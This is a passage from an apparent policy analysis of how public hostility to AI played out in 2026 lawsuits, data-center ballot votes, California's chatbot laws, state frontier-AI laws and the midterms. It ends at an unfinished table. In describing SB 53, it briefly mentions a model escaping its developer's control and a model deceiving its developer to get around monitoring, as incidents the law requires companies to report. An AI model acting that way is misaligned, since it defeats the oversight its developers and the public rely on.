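Public hostility probably has most influence on whether people sue and who represents them. Edelson, like most injury firms, is paid only when it wins. A lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026* expected the wave of social media litigation to continue because public sentiment "increasingly favors holding corporations accountable". But the growing number of suits is an imperfect measure of hostility. The Tumbler Ridge school shooting accounts for most of the suits against OpenAI, and its survivors would have reason to sue even a popular company.

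Hostility can also raise the price of a settlement. Tesla's refusal to settle for $60 million looks expensive now, and other defendants' lawyers will have noticed. Character Technologies and Google settled Garcia before it reached a jury, but the terms are secret, so it is impossible to tell what they feared. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew from mediation over Tumbler Ridge, perhaps because it thinks its legal defenses are strong enough to end the cases before they reach a jury.

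Attorneys general respond to public feeling more directly. Six of the eight states that sued in October were due to elect an attorney general less than three weeks later. But Meta's $17.1 billion settlement in August explains the timing equally well, since it had just shown how much money such cases can bring in.

Public hostility to AI does not replace the legal grounds and evidence that plaintiffs need. Judges decide whether ChatGPT is a product and whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. Jurors decide whether a warning would have prevented a shooting, but only if the plaintiffs have enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it would have. Many of the pending cases could end before jurors' opinions of AI matter.

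## What happens when AI rules are put to a public vote?

Voters can act on their opinion of AI without being injured, hiring a lawyer or getting a judge's permission. In 2026 they voted mainly on data centers, and chose to limit them in nearly every contest. Several groups in California proposed ballot measures that would have regulated AI companies directly. None reached the ballot, but one contributed to a chatbot law that the state legislature passed in August.

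### Forty contests out of 41

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. They favored limits in 40, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeating 13 that would have helped them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
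| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers that seek tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
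| Advisory question in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Permission for particular sites | 6 | Wilmington (4) and Ashville, Ohio; Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

Ohio had 21 of the contests, more than the other nine states combined.

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted every planned facility. Nine of the measures were advisory, and the Maine moratoriums expire after six months. Grove City now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over half a million gallons of water a day, but voters there can still allow such projects.

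The margins were wide. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of all voters sided against data centers. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The measure requires voter approval before the city creates a large tax incremental district, an area where future growth in property taxes helps pay for development.

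More than half of the November measures began as citizen petitions, so many of the contests took place where opponents had already organized. But the towns may not be very unusual, since Gallup's March poll found that most Americans opposed AI data centers near them. Confusion doesn't explain the results either. According to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025), voters who are unsure about a measure tend to reject it, and in 27 of the 40 contests rejecting the measure meant voting against limits.

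Some opponents never got a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March that residents could not hold a referendum on the city's tax incentives for a data center. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The town clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected a similar number of signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, the city council repealed the ordinance petitioners had challenged, which removed the need for a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

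By November 13, voters had favored limits in 46 of 47 data center measures, counting six earlier contests (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more measures were on December ballots. Two of them, in Clarksville, Arkansas, concerned up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, so they dealt with the project's financing and not directly with whether to build it. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, were to decide whether to ban data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more.

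### What Harwood rejected

Harwood voted 325 to 105 against an amendment to its city charter. Rogelberg (2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*) presented Harwood as the only American town to vote in favor of data centers, but the vote was not on whether residents wanted one.

The amendment would have added steps before the city could approve any large project (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). An independent professional would have reviewed the developer's technical information. The city would have had to publish more of that information, hold at least one public hearing, and justify its decision in writing with substantial evidence. The amendment would not have applied to the multibillion-dollar data center that the Texas company Applied Digital already had under way, for which the city council had rezoned 320 acres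 in September 2025.

So the measure gave little to residents who were angry about that data center, and it gave other businesses a reason to worry. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed it, said the requirements would have been a financial burden on a small city. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for it, said the speed of the existing project had "blindsided" residents. Members of Voices of Harwood, the group behind the measure, blamed much of the defeat on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

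These explanations are compatible, and 430 votes aren't enough to show which mattered most. But Harwood's was the November measure most like AI safety laws, many of which also rely on outside review, disclosure and written reasons. Such rules are easy to attack as expensive paperwork and harder than a ban to explain to angry voters.

### Land, power and water

These votes decide what a developer may build on a piece of land and how much electricity and water it may use. None of them held a company responsible for harm its AI systems cause. Even if a vote had forced Pellam, the company in the hypothetical case, to move its computers from Ohio to Texas, its chatbot would still have told Ana Ruiz that her two medicines were safe together.

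Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people at their doors almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Banning data centers protects people who live nearby from pollution and water shortages that can endanger their health, but it does not protect the users of AI models.

The votes could still slow AI development by delaying the construction of computing capacity. MultiState, a consultancy that tracks state legislation, argues in *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) that successful restrictions could substantially reduce the capacity available for AI, since companies design the largest proposed data centers for training and running models. Levy (2026) writes in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that local opposition had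 already disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies by late August.

The individual projects are large. The Janesville measure covers a former General Motors site where a developer proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings that would draw 800 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). The Wilmington referendums concerned a $6 billion project. Janesville's voters haven't blocked anything yet, but they have given themselves the right to decide on plans for the site, and if they reject one, any new plan needs its own vote.

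All 47 measures were local, which is the strongest reason to expect a small effect on AI, since a developer that loses in one town can look for land in another. Statewide limits would be harder to escape, but they have been much harder to pass. MultiState reports that more communities in Maine turned to local ballots after the governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a state moratorium. In Ohio, a proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, and voters did not decide on it in November.

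Even if local bans slow construction, they would slow it for careful and careless companies alike, so they would not reward a company for testing its models better.

### From a veto to a ballot fight

California's fight over chatbots concerned what AI systems say to people. In 2025 the legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, which the state defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The definition can include general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

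The stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. He supported its aims but wrote that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). He promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

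Newsom signed the milder bill, SB 243. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in its original form, to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Its private right of action lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees and an injunction. The fixed sum helps plaintiffs whose injury is real but hard to measure in dollars. If a court counted each missed reminder separately, a teenager harmed after 50 of them could claim $50,000 without proving a loss of that size.

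A week after the veto, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, filed a citizen initiative that revived much of the bill. The California Kids AI Safety Act would also have created four risk levels for AI products used by children, required independent safety audits and banned smartphones in class. Children who suffered actual harm could have sued for $5,000 per violation up to $1 million, or three times their losses, whichever was greater, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. They could have sued over harm caused by social media platforms as well as by AI products.

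OpenAI filed its own initiative in December. It largely repeated what SB 243 already required, and critics told CalMatters that it was a manipulative attempt to block stronger rules. It could have blocked them without persuading anyone to vote against the stricter measure, because each initiative provided that if both passed, the one with more "yes" votes would win. Voters who wanted to protect children and didn't study the details might well have approved both, and OpenAI's initiative would then have needed only slightly more votes to win.

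### The merger

On January 9, 2026, the two sides replaced their initiatives with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or claiming to be sentient. It dropped the smartphone ban and a rule against letting minors use chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also dropped the private right of action, leaving enforcement to the attorney general and financial penalties, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

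Other child safety groups objected. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California wrote to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing state protections, and that it defined the "severe harms" it covered so narrowly that companies could escape liability for damage to children's mental health. John Bennett, CITED's director, complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone. He expected advocates to propose something very strong and then negotiate from there in the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

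Bennett also worried that the measure would be hard to change, because lawmakers would have needed a two-thirds vote to amend it. State senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 243, raised the same problem. Making a law hard to change has advantages when the law is strong. Tobacco lobbyists might have had more trouble after Proposition 99 if California lawmakers had been less able to divert its money. But protecting a weak law from change helps the industry, and AI changes so quickly that even a good rule may soon need revision.

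Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. That reply did not address the specific complaints. Its founder, James Steyer, argued more practically that competing measures would confuse voters, and said he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted for children.

His position was weaker than the public's distrust of AI companies might suggest. Common Sense had announced $1 million for its campaign, while Uber, DoorDash and other companies had spent $200 million to pass a 2020 California initiative on gig workers. Polling was also mixed. Large majorities told one pollster that AI companies should be liable for their chatbots' advice, but when Klaus and colleagues asked Californians about family members using AI for companionship, 46 percent were concerned and 43 percent were not.

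Steyer also said that ideally the legislature would pass similar rules quickly and save everyone the cost of a campaign. In February the sponsors shelved the initiative.

### The legislature takes over

Padilla and two Assembly members, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, wrote SB 1119, later named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the bill builds on the framework in the shelved initiative. It also restored the right to sue.

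A legislature can rewrite a bill in response to objections, which voters cannot do with an initiative. On April 14 the California Chamber of Commerce (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it. The Chamber asked them to limit the bill's privacy and discrimination harms to violations of existing law, and complained that the bill did not define the size of its penalties. Within a week, committee amendments had tied both harms to state and federal law and set penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

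The Chamber also objected to letting families recover punitive damages and to counting each missed notice as a separate violation. The June version of the bill still allowed harmed children or their parents to sue over any violation and seek punitive damages.

That changed on August 28, three days before the final vote. An amendment narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. In a letter to Newsom dated the same day as the amendment, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the bill. The letter lists the provisions the company supports, including audits and age checks, and does not mention the right to sue. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have influenced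 the amendment, but it doesn't show that it did, because other companies were lobbying too.

The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on September 10. The table shows how far each version would have let a harmed person sue.

| Version | Date | Who could sue, apart from the government |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 | Vetoed October 2025 | Nobody, since it never became law |
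| SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Common Sense initiative | Filed October 2025 | Children who suffered actual harm, including harm from social media |
| OpenAI initiative | Filed December 2025 | Little change, since it largely repeated SB 243 |
| Merged initiative | January 2026, shelved in February | Nobody, since only the attorney general would enforce it |
| SB 1119, spring drafts | March to June 2026 | Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, over any violation |
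| SB 1119, as signed | September 2026 | Families harmed by four kinds of violation |

The four kinds concern referrals to crisis services, notices to parents, default protections and harmful outputs, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Harmful outputs include encouragement of self-harm, sexual material, romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends. A company is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent them.

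The right to sue doesn't cover the law's rules on risk assessments, independent audits or targeted advertising. This is sensible in one respect, because a missing audit rarely injures a particular child, and a public prosecutor can bring a case without an injured child. But the preventive duties will be enforced only if officials have the time and the will.

Adam's Law could spare the families it covers some of the obstacles that threaten the pending suits against OpenAI. They would not have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product or that its maker owed a child a duty, because the statute creates the duty. They would still have to show that a violation of the law caused the harm, and a company could still argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes.

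Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. Companies must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that asking users to state their age will probably not be enough. A company that keeps minors out faces almost none of the other requirements. Adults like Ruiz gain no new right to sue and would still depend on tort law.

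### Did the threat of a vote help?

The initiatives probably made the law broader and easier to pass. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the vetoed bill in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. A year later, the company was urging Newsom to sign a law with audits, time limits and age checks. It would have had trouble calling those rules unworkable after endorsing most of them in its own initiative. The threat of the initiatives also changed how other businesses saw the legislature. In its letter, the Chamber praised lawmakers for taking up the subject and contrasted this with initiatives that would have limited the role of business groups.

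The initiatives should not get too much credit, because lawmakers would probably have passed something in 2026 anyway. Newsom had already promised a new bill in his veto message when the first initiative was filed. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories had demanded stronger safeguards in December, and lawsuits by bereaved families kept the subject in the news.

The ballot threat did less for the right to sue. Common Sense bargained that right away, so the merged measure was weaker than SB 243 here, at least for the new duties it would have created. Legislators restored the right, then narrowed it at the end of the session. Families ended up with more than the merged initiative offered but less than Common Sense had first proposed. This outcome fits Bennett's advice that advocates start with a strong demand and bargain in public. It also suggests that the merger could have done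 damage if its sponsors had kept going and won.

Steyer could fairly answer that nobody knows whether the original initiative would have passed over OpenAI's opposition. If it had lost, companies could have told lawmakers that even Californians rejected the idea, and Newsom would have had less reason to sign Adam's Law.

### What it costs to ask the voters

Most citizen initiatives never reach the voters, though they seem well suited to regulating an unpopular industry. Since California introduced them in 1911, 19 percent of the 2,152 initiatives submitted there have collected enough signatures to reach the ballot, and only 35 percent of those have passed, according to Klaus and colleagues. Roughly one in 15 of the initiatives submitted has become law.

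To reach the ballot, a proposed California statute needs 546,651 valid signatures within six months, or about 3,000 a day. A constitutional amendment needs 874,641. CalMatters reported the higher number for the merged chatbot measure, and LAist reported the lower one. Common Sense announced $1 million, or $1.83 for each signature its original measure required, and would still have had to pay for the campaign afterwards. Supporters and opponents of ballot measures spent nearly $400 million in 2024, and more than $700 million in both 2020 and 2022, according to MultiState.

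These costs favor sponsors with money. They also explain why initiatives are useful as threats. For about a decade, California has let sponsors withdraw a measure before the election, so they can collect signatures, show lawmakers what voters might do, and then drop the measure in exchange for a bill. Companies can do this too. By filing a mild initiative, OpenAI gained a place in negotiations with Common Sense before legislators had written anything.

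Three other proposals for the 2026 ballot dealt with AI companies more directly. One would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of an AI model if its members suspected a catastrophic risk to Californians. The other two responded to OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. They would have required nonprofits making such a change to dedicate their assets to the benefit of humanity, and created a commission that could shut down AI models. None of the three reached the ballot.

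If voters had approved the commission on catastrophic risk, it could have acted before anyone was hurt, which the lawsuits against AI companies can't do. But its supporters needed hundreds of thousands of signatures for a danger that few people list among their main worries about AI. In Clarksville, by comparison, residents turned in 425 signatures to force a vote on each of the two bond measures. People who fear a dangerous model also have to persuade voters about a harm that hasn't happened yet. Laws aimed at the most capable models have so far come from legislatures.

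## Do legislatures turn hostility to AI into safety law?

Legislatures, unlike juries and ballot measures, have produced safety rules, but public hostility to AI has contributed less to those rules than to laws about children and data centers. California, New York and Illinois now regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier models). In California and New York, specialists shaped the rules and the governors insisted on versions that leading companies could accept.

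### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, which came first, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

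| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
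| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but also requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to require this of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

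Unlike a damages suit, these laws can apply before anyone suffers harm. Suppose again that Pellam, the maker of Ana Ruiz's chatbot, finds that its newest model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and releases it anyway. If Pellam were big enough for SB 53 to cover and the release broke its own published framework, California's attorney general could sue at once. The attorney general could also sue over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Companies must also report some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

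But SB 53 doesn't forbid a company to release a dangerous model, and a developer that writes a lax framework and follows it has mostly complied. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, based on the $16.3 billion in revenue reported in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Penalties are unlikely to multiply as Meta's did in New Mexico's privacy case, where jurors counted nearly 44 million violations, because a missing incident report is a single violation.

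Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets injured people sue. They don't help Ruiz, because bad advice to one patient falls far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The public may not learn much either. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and companies can black out trade secrets in what they publish. A November report on Anthropic shows how much redaction can hide. The evaluation group METR spent several months studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It complained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

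### How the laws passed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the attorney general sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

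Public opinion can't explain why the first bill failed and the second succeeded, since Pew's measure of concern about AI barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The difference was that the second bill no longer held developers responsible for failing to prevent a catastrophe.

New York's law lost strength in much the same way. The version the legislature passed by wide margins in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for something closer to California's law. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, headlined its report "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban on risky releases and cut the penalties by 90%. The law kept its 72-hour deadline for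 reporting safety incidents, which is much tighter than California's usual one. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

Hostility to AI may help explain the wide margins in New York's legislature. It did not stop Hochul from changing the text, probably because few voters distinguish a duty to publish a safety plan from a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

Specialists probably also deserve more of the credit than the public backlash for the audit requirement in Illinois. Independent auditing is hardly a popular slogan, and Irwin and colleagues list it among the demands of the AI safety lobby. The requirement could still suggest that legislators were growing bolder as the backlash spread, since California's lawmakers had dropped a similar one from SB 53.

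Companies have also used state laws they find acceptable to argue for federal rules. After SB 53 passed, the Software & Information Industry Association called on Congress to create a unified national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Such a framework might displace the state laws.

### What happened in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centers and children's use of chatbots. The morning after the vote, Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 261 House seats and perhaps 56 Senate seats (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

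Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against tech companies or data centers. Republicans used the issue too, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI, and a super PAC with President Trump's backing attacked Democrats over their links to data centers. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

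AI money came from several sources. The table draws on *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that try to influence AI policy.

| Group | Who funds or runs it | What it wants | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
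| Public First | Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, four of the five Republicans Gage lists lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | To make AI money politically toxic | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | A Democratic Party that stands up to the industry | All six candidates it opposed lost |

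By Gage's count, super PACs on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, less than the $44.4 million spent by those on the other side, for a total of $72.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million from a different tracker. But Leading the Future began with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left, so either some of the $100 million was only pledged or the network spent heavily on things that Gage's figures leave out.

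The biggest fight was over a Manhattan congressional primary in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry kept Bores out of Congress but did not get an obviously friendlier member. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a San Francisco seat with Public First's support.

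Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The industry did better in Florida's 25th district, where the Democrat it supported, Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican whom Public First had backed.

Groups can pad their win rates by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The perfect records in the table have a different weakness, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, as Gage notes. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so their 11 victories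 involved ten people. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of one of the ten, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, who is a Democrat.

Campaign money can influence lawmakers even if it wins few races. Legislators who expect millions of dollars in attack ads may vote differently, much as defendants who expect a hostile jury may settle. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress depends on fear of such ads. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry after its losses.

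### How far AI decided anyone's vote

Polls seem to conflict on how much AI matters to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when The New York Times and Siena asked voters in October to name the most important issue in their own words, fewer than half of 1 percent named AI or data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent considered AI the country's most important problem.

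The questions differ enough to explain most of this gap. A voter can call five issues "major" but can name only one as the most important, and a pollster who mentions AI reminds people of it. The free-choice answers are better evidence of what decided votes, though the exit poll is better evidence that attacking AI companies lost candidates few votes.

Hashim concludes that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, such as the data center contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Both could be right if that anxiety influenced votes through other complaints, such as electricity bills.

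Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small number of intense voters can matter more than their share suggests. Such voters have had that effect on gun control and abortion. He may be right about future elections, but it is hard to name a 2026 congressional race that such voters clearly decided over AI.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The most drastic federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence (usually meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all tasks) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

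The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), that the bill would cover AI systems that already exist. Such a ban is hard to write because it comes too late if it applies only once superintelligence exists, but may cover useful products if it applies to early signs of superintelligence.

The bill will almost certainly die when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. METR's report made that danger seem closer by estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

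Opponents can block most Senate bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed, so with 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and, on Hashim's highest estimate, 29 Republican representatives. A ban is unlikely to attract that many, and some Democrats don't want one either. Irwin and colleagues describe a party divided between supporters of moratoriums, business-friendly members who would rather pace development than ban it, and others who want to begin with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have. A party insider told them, "There is no plan."

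A milder law has better prospects. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. This would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to act. Hashim also thinks the defeat could persuade Trump to sign a strong bill. That looks optimistic, since Trump told foreign leaders two weeks later that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

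### Should safety advocates join the wider backlash?

Few people worry mainly about catastrophic AI, and they disagree about whether to ally with the many who are angry about AI's effects on jobs, power bills and children.

Supporters of an alliance argue that warnings about extinction mobilize too few people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) attribute the lack of lasting mobilization partly to people avoiding thoughts of death and underestimating exponential growth. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, contrasts the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and ended the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than attending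 a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Another post on the forum, *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, urges advocates to go to unions, churches and town halls.

The policy writer Anton Leicht is a prominent critic of this approach. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that most political support for regulating AI doesn't come from arguments about catastrophe, so a mass movement would have to draw on other grievances and fit its message to them. He fears that such a movement would promote unworkable or misguided policies. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a different objection, about credibility. It imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth but also posts constantly about zoning reform, so that people begin to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

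In spring 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on new data centers until Congress passed laws making AI "safe and effective", sharing its economic gains and preventing it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* notes that the bill never defined "safe". When they announced the bill, Sanders spoke at length about threats to human survival, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in this coalition, but accepts that joining it may be the only way to get them heard.

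The populists are wary too. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development", and Anthropic's funding of Public First is some evidence for that charge.

The laws that have passed partly support Leicht's worry. Where anger was strongest, voters and legislators dealt with children's chatbots and data centers, and those rules do little about a model that could help build a weapon. But those measures did not crowd out laws about severe risk. Illinois passed SB 315 in the middle of the backlash, and California passed Adam's Law, on children's chatbots, less than a year after SB 53.

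The angrier campaign, for Adam's Law, won families the right to sue under parts of the law, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Bereaved parents gave lawmakers a reason to include that right. Advocates worried about a catastrophe that hasn't happened have no such witnesses, and appealing to other people's anger would not give them any.

### The risk of a party split

Some advocates fear that allying with the left will turn Republicans against AI safety. Public First tried to prevent this by supporting candidates in both parties, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. Those losses are weak evidence about whether the strategy works, because Republicans lost in so many places.

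garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a popular cause doesn't suffer from having partisan friends. The post's examples include Trump's retreat on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism, and right-wing users who agreed with Sanders about surveillance cameras while insulting him. Both examples concern things that people could already see or pay for. Rules for frontier models are more obscure, and voters who know little about an issue may be readier to follow their party.

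So far the partisan divide depends on the subject. California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. But California's Republicans hardly opposed Adam's Law, and eight of the nine attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans. Republican officials act on hostility to AI mostly over harm to children and false advertising.

The broad alliance may have helped frontier safety most by stopping the moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress considered in summer 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn killed the proposal by abandoning a deal with Ted Cruz within a day of making it, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Leicht, in *the flood*, describes the alliance against the moratorium as almost impossibly broad, including child safety groups, labor unions and both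 ends of the political spectrum. He thinks it is good at blocking bills but hard to unite behind one. When Congress takes up a federal law in 2027, unions, parents' groups and safety advocates will each have to decide what they would give up to get it.

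## Can hostility to AI close off ways of enforcing safety?

Public hostility to AI could close off ways of enforcing safety, because companies that fear hostile juries and legislatures have more reason to seek protection from them. In any bargain over a federal AI law, the industry will probably ask first for preemption of state law. So far there is little sign that hostility is having this effect. Most attempts to close an enforcement route since 2025 have had other causes, and in Congress public hostility has worked against them.

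| What could close a route | Latest status | Part played by public hostility |
|---|---|---|
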